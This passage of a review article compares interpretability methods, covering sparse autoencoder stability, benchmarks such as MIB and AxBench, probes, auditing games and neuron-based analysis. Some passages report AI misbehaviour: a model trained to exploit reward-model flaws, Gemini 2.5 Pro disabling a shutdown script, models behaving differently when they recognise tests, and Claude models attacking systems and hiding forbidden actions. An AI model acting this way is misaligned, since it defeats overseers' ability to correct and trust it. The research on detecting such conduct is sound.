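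Some unmatched units are still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the nearest unit in the other SAE pointed in an almost perpendicular direction. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement, though with smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more consistent. Google DeepMind told them that all the original Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement among those SAEs can't rule out an effect of the seed.

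In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across runs. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained it, and unstable if at most 5% did. They then compared several designs, all with 16,384 units.

| SAE type | Active units | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
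|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

These SAEs agree more than Paulo and Belrose's did, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries. But more stable SAEs are not necessarily more accurate. TopK was among the least stable designs here, yet it found the most true features in Korznikov and colleagues' test. An L1 penalty, meanwhile, could produce the same absorbed features in every run.

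Unstable features also have less effect on the model. Because they are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features, and the damage was still much smaller. Many unstable features respond to fragments of words. Longer training reduced the share of features that were unstable, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The individual features changed between runs, but the subspace they occupied was more consistent. If several features lie in one plane, two SAEs can describe the same plane with different sets of directions. In GPT-2, the main directions among one run's unstable features accounted for other runs' unstable features almost as well as for its own. An artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane, showed that this explanation is possible. SAEs recovered the other 80 in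 nearly every run, but the units they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

This agreement is weaker than it may sound, because two runs can find the same large region without sharing any features in it. The unstable features had an effective dimension of 59–65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also accept that some unstable features may have another cause.

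To fix this, they pool the features from several SAEs, remove near-duplicates, keep the features most likely to reappear, and briefly train the new dictionary. This dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. The method needs several training runs, and because it selects features that are likely to recur, it can't show that the recurring features are the ones the model uses.

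### Features from random networks

In Bricken and colleagues' control, many units from a shuffled one-layer model were easy to describe, although shuffling had erased everything the model had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the randomized models. A language model labelled 100 units from each SAE and used each label to judge which highlighted tokens activated that unit.

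In the largest model, the scores for random and trained weights overlapped, but in smaller models the random versions did worse. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the scores fell almost to chance. The labels therefore depend partly on regularities in the text, which a random network preserves because it gives repeated tokens related activations.

In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. Researchers who claim that an SAE has found learned features should therefore train the same kind of SAE on a randomised copy of the model and report a measure that differs between the two. One such measure is the variety of tokens a unit responds to. Another is the share of stable features, which fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues trained their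 SAEs on a random GPT-2.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. They fixed the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its start. In Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72. The restricted SAEs are not fully random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the starting direction still allows a turn of 37°, and the versions with a fixed encoder or decoder still learn the other half. The results show that these scores can't establish that ordinary SAE features are right, though they don't prove that the features are wrong.

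### Labels and steering

Labels can fit a unit's strongest activations but not the rest, and sampling examples from its whole range doesn't fully solve this. Paulo and Belrose gave the labelling model 40 examples from across each unit's range, then tested the labels on equal numbers of texts that activate the unit and texts that don't. The labels scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter scored below 0.62.

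Steering is supposed to provide an independent check, since a unit for a concept should affect how the model writes about that concept. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results for Claude 3 Sonnet using public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They could extract features and steer with them, but the effect depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes.

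Successful steering is weak support for a label if researchers chose the layer and strength after seeing what worked. Fixing both in advance and testing many prompts would make the check more demanding. Ronge and colleagues used a different model and different SAEs from Anthropic's, so their study can't show that the original demonstrations were wrong, only that they may not generalise. They conclude that safety research should focus more on reliably predicting and controlling a model's output than on interpreting its internal representations.

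### Conditions for a unique answer

Many researchers treat these faults as engineering problems. The training objective is known to cause absorption, and TopK's near-perfect score on equally common features shows that an SAE can find the correct set of features when one exists. Paulo and Belrose doubt that one exists in real models. They regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a list of the features the model "truly" uses. Circular and other curved representations support their view, because many sets of directions can describe the same curve.

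Mathematical results on identifiability, the question of whether data determine a unique answer, help to separate these views. Consider first a dictionary that is already known. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the activation strengths are unique only under conditions such as low coherence, meaning that no two directions are too similar. A standard theorem guarantees that a description with k active features is the sparsest possible, and the only one that sparse, if

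k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. However one arranges 16,384 directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.035, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features. The TopK SAEs in the table above use 64.

The answer may still be unique, because the theorem covers the worst case. A weaker condition, the restricted isometry property, requires every small group of directions to be nearly perpendicular, and it can guarantee a unique answer with more active features. But researchers have no practical way to check it for a large dictionary, and they don't know whether SAEs learn dictionaries that satisfy it. Even if a dictionary satisfies it, the SAE's encoder may be too simple to find the unique answer.

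Learning the dictionary itself requires further assumptions about the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a proof by Cui and colleagues that SAEs recover the true features if the features are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive dot product. A space with n dimensions has room for at most 2n such directions, but the SAEs in the seed experiments had more than 20n units. The proof therefore can't apply if the model has as many features as those SAEs have units. A 2025 proof by Tang and colleagues relies on an approximation that holds only when features are sparse enough.

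Dhor and Chen argue that better tuning can't make SAE features unique, because the training objective depends only on one layer's activations and not on what the next layer does with them. They add a penalty that favours dictionaries whose features still describe the activations after the next layer has acted. At the same sparsity, the penalty reduced the disagreement between estimates from two halves of the data by 41%. However, the unique description in their theory is a set of numbers rather than a list of features.

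Both views can be right about different features. About half of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs recurred almost every time, and better objectives may correct many of their gaps. Features that share a plane or lie on a curve may have no correct set of directions. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit of analysis as a hypothesis, which here means repeating a result with dictionaries of other sizes and seeds. If the features change but their subspace stays the same, the subspace is the better unit for that explanation.

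## How features compare with simpler methods in tests

A dictionary of SAE features can be useful even if it isn't the only correct one. Researchers test its usefulness by comparing features with simpler methods on the same task. Features have mostly done worse when the researchers already knew what they were looking for, but the evidence is more favourable when they didn't.

### A common test for circuits

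Researchers had usually tested each new method on their own tasks and metrics, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests every method on the same prompts and corrupted versions of those prompts, using the same metrics. Its tasks include indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

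In the circuit track, each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, patches the rest with corrupted values, and measures faithfulness f at each size. If C_k is the circuit with a fraction k of the connections, the two scores are

circuit performance ratio = ∫ f(C_k) dk

circuit–model distance = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

where k runs from 0 to 1. Suppose f is 0.6 for all circuits up to half the model's size and 1 for all larger ones. The ratio is 0.8 and the distance 0.2. The two add up to 1 unless some circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. The ratio rewards that omission, while the distance penalises it. Scoring many sizes also means that a method's result doesn't depend on one well-chosen threshold.

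The table shows the distance for three combinations of task and model, where lower is better. The first column of figures is for a small model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. It shows the same area under the curve that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC, so higher is better.

| Method | Known circuit | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
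|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Gradient scores for whole nodes | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

EAP-IG, the method that averages gradients between the clean and corrupted prompts, did best on average across the benchmark. It often beat real patching, whose effects it is supposed to estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are missing together. Circuits made of whole nodes did badly because adding a node means adding all its outgoing edges.

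These results are stronger evidence for the gradient shortcuts than agreement with hand-found circuits was, although no method was best in every case. On the harder science questions, for example, plain EAP had a distance of 0.18 and EAP-IG 0.22. Later entrants improved on these baselines, and according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective additions were combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions.

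### Locating a known variable

The second track of MIB tests SAE features directly. Each method is given an algorithm with named variables and has to find where the model represents one of them. The track scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy.

For multiple-choice questions, one variable is the position of the right answer and another is its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the original question and second in another question that uses different letters. Swapping in the position from the other question should make the model give the letter that stands second in the original question. Swapping in the letter should make it give the right answer's letter from the other question. A method that mixes up the two variables will fail one of these tests.

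Distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace for the variable from the algorithm's predictions, performed best. The other methods learn which units in a fixed set to swap. These units can be SAE features from public dictionaries or single coordinates of the hidden vector, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons. The table gives the average accuracy (%) across layers in Llama-3.1 8B.

| Variable | Learned subspace | Single coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
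|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, colour questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the answer, easy science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Whether to carry a one in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

The learned subspace has an advantage because it is trained to fit the variable being tested. Comparing SAE features with single coordinates is fairer because both are selected by the same procedure, and the SAE features did worse than the coordinates in every row. Splitting the activations into SAE features therefore made these variables no easier to isolate. The result doesn't make coordinates the natural units, since the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status.

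None of the methods found good evidence of a variable for carrying the one. Either the models don't use such a variable, or they store it in a form these methods can't separate. In the 2025 shared task, maps with non-linear parts did substantially better than the original baselines. But Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can match a network to an algorithm the network doesn't implement, so a higher score from such a map needs further checks.

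Better reconstruction does not reliably make SAEs more useful either. In 2025 Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published SAEBench, a set of eight tests, along with more than 200 SAEs of different designs. The tests cover interpretability, the separation of related concepts, and uses such as making a model forget a topic. SAEs with a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, the usual measure, often did no better on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less well than other designs but were much better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with dictionary size. Chanin's later criticism of the standard SAE tests is a reason to distrust small differences between designs, but the difference in separating concepts was large.

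### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Researchers had also hoped to use features to detect a concept inside a model and control how much the model expresses it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had, at least nominally, its own SAE feature.

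They had GPT-4o mini write 144 training examples per concept. The test examples included hard cases, such as texts that use a word from the concept in another sense. One of the baselines was difference in means, which needs almost no training. Its direction is

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it.

The dot product of w with an activation detects the concept. Adding a multiple of w to the activation steers the model towards it.

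For steering, a language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a method can't succeed by filling every answer with the concept and ignoring the question. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

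| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both uses | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
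| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

In detection tests, SAE features chosen by their labels did far worse than linear probes. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training examples to choose a feature, it closed about 90% of the gap to difference in means. The dictionaries therefore contained good detectors, but the published labels often pointed to the wrong features. Counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the model, worked about as well as the best SAE feature.

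The ranking was different for steering, where SAE features beat linear probes but remained far behind prompting and fine-tuning. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it can apparently have little effect on what the model writes. Choosing a feature because it detected the concept well didn't improve steering either. Prompting gained more from model size than the other methods, scoring about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one.

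Wu and colleagues accept that the poor results are partly due to the automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Others have argued that researchers were choosing the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes between features that respond to a concept in the input and features that promote it in the output. Leaving out features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports related early evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

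Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further and used a supervised procedure to select and label features, which brought SAE features close to LoRA's score on AxBench. Even when they used only the parts of the procedure that rely on interpreting features, the chosen features tended to produce the effects their labels described. The original AxBench results therefore underestimate what SAEs can do. But LoRA was well behind prompting in those results, and SAEs lose some of their appeal as an unsupervised method if choosing features requires supervision.

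### Probes for a known target

Probing looked like a more promising use for SAEs. If a dictionary has already separated the concepts, a classifier should need only a few features, which might help when training data are scarce or misleading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea on 113 classification datasets. They made the task harder by using few examples, making one class much rarer than the other, including wrong labels, or using test data that differed from the training data.

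SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but some such wins are to be expected among 113 datasets. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary classifiers would help someone who picks the best classifier using validation data. Adding them brought no consistent improvement in any of the four conditions. This is a good design because it tests whether the SAE improves on the methods a careful researcher would already use.

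Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in March 2025 on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, a task closer to practical safety work. The team trained probes on one set of requests and tested them on different ones, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fit the training data and worked on similar requests, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

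Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations. The reconstruction must have lost some of the relevant information, so limiting the number of features can't be the whole explanation. The team had predicted that probes built from interpretable features would generalise better, but they generalised worse.

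### Finding what nobody has labelled

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can't discover a behaviour that nobody has thought to label. For an auditing game in 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective. They taught it about invented flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective tried to find it.

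Three teams succeeded, using SAE features, searches of the training data and attempts to make the model reveal itself in conversation. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, failed. This is evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps, but it doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, because the successful teams had both kinds of access.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) tests one feature more directly. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated requests. The paper compares SAE activations before and after such training to find features that had become more active. One of them, the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model towards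 this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned model away from it reduced them.

The researchers didn't have to guess the cause before they started, and they confirmed it with interventions in both directions. Subtracting one model's average activations from the other's would also have given a direction to steer with, but without examples of ordinary text that suggest what the direction means.

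Newer discoveries have come from other tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the SAE's list of features with ordinary text. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce the reconstruction error. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

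This training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the first model could write something plausible but false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases with independent methods. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the descriptions did better than agents with baseline tools, and they could succeed even without the training data. This comparison isolates the tool's benefit better than the auditing game did.

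Single neurons can also help with discovery. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features show a similar pattern, but neurons require no extra training.

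### Does the division of labour hold?

Many researchers now reconcile these results by saying that SAEs are for discovery and probes are for known targets. DeepMind's interpretability team takes roughly this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team considers SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, citing as examples the hidden objective, the planning of rhymes, and representations of whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. But when researchers have a clear question, the team recommends building a dataset to answer it.

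Probes are good at detecting known targets, but in AxBench they were worse than SAE features at steering models. Prompting, fine-tuning and a direction trained for steering all did better than both.

The evidence that SAEs help with discovery is weaker, because few discovery studies compare them with equally determined attempts using simpler methods. Where researchers have made that comparison, SAEs have not always been necessary. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find misleading cues and poor labels in their datasets, then got similar results with simple baselines.

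DeepMind's team also describes investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. This was a problem of discovery, since the cause was unknown. The team found the cause by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations. The model was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish its tasks and to allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

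A feature that responds to only some cases of deception can still be enough for discovery, because it can give an auditor the idea of looking for deception. The auditor can then build a dataset and train a probe. The gaps that absorption leaves are therefore less harmful at this stage, but they become serious if the auditor finds no suspicious feature and concludes that the model has no hidden problems.

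### Two laboratories change course

Because of these negative results, the DeepMind team announced in March 2025 that it would put less effort into SAEs. In December it set out a broader programme that it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues write that they had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by reconstruction and sparsity, but in hindsight could not say what a somewhat lower error allowed anyone to do. They learned more from tasks such as probing and unlearning, where a method can clearly fail.

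They now start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and choose a task on current models that measures progress towards it. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading a model's reasoning, probes and steering. For open-ended exploration, they recommend a time limit, after which researchers should show that their insight helps with some objective task. They accept complex methods if simpler ones have failed and the complex method demonstrably works.

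The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda stresses that simple steering worked better than more complex methods. SAE features offered no advantage, although researchers had hoped SAEs would find cleaner directions for this sort of use.

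Anthropic announced its own change in interpretability priorities on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't express and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

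Lindsey puts more emphasis on new demand than on disappointing results. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the simple approach that explained Gemini's behaviour will work less often, and tools that read activations will matter more.

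### The case for continuing

Robert Wiblin introduces an interview with Nanda by reporting that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", because Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Others think the shift away from this vision gives up too much. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six separate orientations, each with its own aims and assumptions.

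One argument for continuing this research is that only a much more complete account of a network could support a claim that it has no hidden objective. A probe can find the kinds of deception its labels cover, and an SAE may suggest others, but neither can show that there are no more.

A second argument is that benchmarks may favor the wrong research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods require the extra work of examining a model's internals, yet compete on the same score as methods that skip it. Projects then survive if they beat the baseline, whether or not they explain anything. The paper gives natural language autoencoders as an example of a method that falls short on both performance and explanation, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given explanation. The objection has some force against tests like AxBench, where a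 prompt can get the best score without revealing how the model represents a concept, but less against the auditing game, where the task is to find out something true about the model.

Important discoveries are also hard to plan. A critic of DeepMind's programme imagines Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their work would change the world, and to consider only plans that would succeed within ten years. Nanda and colleagues reply that the critic might be right, and say their own team disagrees about this. They want part of the field to continue with basic science, but they think the next researcher to choose a project should usually choose a practical one, because curiosity already draws many people to basic science.

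Much of the disagreement therefore depends on timing. The pragmatic programme makes most sense if dangerous systems arrive soon and resemble current language models. Nanda and colleagues concede that foundational work looks better to someone who expects AI to take a very different form. It also looks better if the older programme failed because of its tools. Cammarata, writing in October 2026, argues that the prospects for understanding whole networks are far better than researchers had feared, because they can study the network's own neurons directly. If that is right, the poor results of SAEs in these tests are weak evidence on whether full reverse-engineering is possible.

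## Neurons and weights as alternative units of analysis

Researchers turned to learned features because they had judged single neurons too hard to interpret. In 2026 several of them reconsidered this judgement, including Cammarata, who had helped establish it in *Zoom In*. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error and doesn't require a second network whose results depend on its random seed. Other researchers have looked for units in the weights, or have trained new models whose weights are easier to interpret.

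### Circuits made of actual neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that some of the earlier evidence against neurons came from comparing SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which have no special status, instead of with the neurons' own activations. They repeated Marks and colleagues' tests of subject–verb agreement on Llama 3.1 8B and found that circuits made of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

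SAE features still did somewhat better until Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. Their method, RelP, holds parts of the nonlinear steps fixed when it calculates gradients. For example, the activation function SiLU multiplies its input z by a proportion σ(z). At z = −2, the proportion is 0.12 and the output is −0.24. The true slope is about −0.09, so multiplying it by the input gives 0.18, which has the wrong sign. If we hold σ(z) at 0.12, the slope is 0.12 and the product is −0.24, which matches the output.

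With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and removing them did nearly as much damage as removing every neuron. SAE circuits needed about as many units, although they could also include error terms. Arora and colleagues also studied the task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that link a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. Because RelP freezes the attention weights, these circuits don't explain why heads attend where they do. A short list of neurons also explains little unless people can tell what each neuron does.

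### Cammarata's rereading of the early evidence

Cammarata argued in October 2026 that neurons can usually serve as units of analysis. The essay reinterprets the two best-known apparent counterexamples from InceptionV1. One is a neuron that responds to cats and cars, which Cammarata now thinks detects a V shape common to both. The other is a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. *Zoom In* presented this as evidence that the network stores the car feature in a combination of neurons so that later layers can recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination, and nobody seems to have published a second circuit of this kind.

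The retraining experiments are stronger evidence than these two examples. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. When Cammarata retrained the model with architectural improvements from later years, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces a network to combine unrelated features, because the smallest versions should then have had the most confusing neurons.

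These results concern an image model, and "interpretable" is a matter of judgement. They suggest that InceptionV1 was a poor example of superposition, but they don't contradict the toy model, which shows what a network can do when features are rare enough. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports the opposite for AlexNet, another image classifier, where principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result fits the view that outdated architectures caused the problem.

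### Poles, and what counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata's main figure is an estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Many current models use gated neurons, which have two sets of incoming weights, g and u. For an input x, the activation is

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

and the neuron adds a times its output vector w to the residual stream. SiLU is close to zero for large negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so g·x acts as a gate. Suppose g·x is 4, which gives SiLU(4) = 3.93. If u·x is 2, the neuron adds 7.9w, and if u·x is −2, it adds −7.9w. The positive and negative activations are the neuron's two poles. They can respond to different kinds of text, and they push the output in opposite directions. Counting poles separately is reasonable for this reason, but a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, then counts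 as two clean units.

Cammarata estimates that another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs and that 2–4% are not yet understood. The audits are preliminary, and according to the essay, the numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated because the labelling tool only looked at earlier text and missed the word "boat" that came just after them.

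Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from neurons that start with one function and add related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching the neuron acquire these responses in order is better evidence of a connection than an explanation invented afterwards, since people can find some link between almost any two things. A useful control would be to ask raters to judge real and randomly assembled sets of responses without telling them which is which.

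*NeuronScope* (2026) also sorts a neuron's activations into a few groups by meaning, but treats the need for several groups as a sign of widespread polysemanticity. The disagreement is therefore partly about when several related responses count as one function.

### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, appeared in November. It stud
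ies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. At every layer and token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%.

This shows that the strong activations account for most of the model's performance, which matters because they are also the easiest to describe. The weak ones may still matter for some abilities, since damage to a rare ability can have little effect on the average loss. In a discussion of SAEs, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that a small rise in loss can also be more serious than it looks. If loss is roughly proportional to training compute to the power −0.05, a 2.9% rise corresponds to dividing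 the compute by 1.029²⁰, or about 1.8. That would still be far better than the tenfold reduction for GPT-4 with an SAE in place, though the two interventions are very different.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table shows the results for the four model families without mixture-of-experts layers.

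| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. A complete account of one prediction in the largest Gemma model might therefore have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons. This estimate is compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons, because those circuits only had to account for the choice between two forms of a verb, while the loss depends on everything involved in predicting ordinary text.

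inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure depends on what one counts. Every token in the Qwen model also passes through a shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. With that expert included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together would bring this down to 12% for the same loss. In two other MoE models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

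### Testing descriptions of neurons

Tigges and colleagues also tried to define a neuron's function by its connections. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This approach can recognise a single function behind texts that look unrelated, which labels that describe only the texts can miss. But the number of modes depends on how similar two cases must be to be grouped together.

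AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. In one test, a model given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because, as with SAE labels, a description that is too broad can pass.

Simulation is a more demanding test of a description. The researchers removed a neuron, which worsened the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with ones that a model had predicted token by token from the description. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair was 0.008, a typical simulation would recover about 0.006. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote passages that activated neurons more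 strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured what drives the neurons, at least at their strongest activations.

The results might still depend on the texts used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly. The post proposes testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, strange tokens that cause odd behaviour, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on these inputs.

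### Judging a neuron by what it adds

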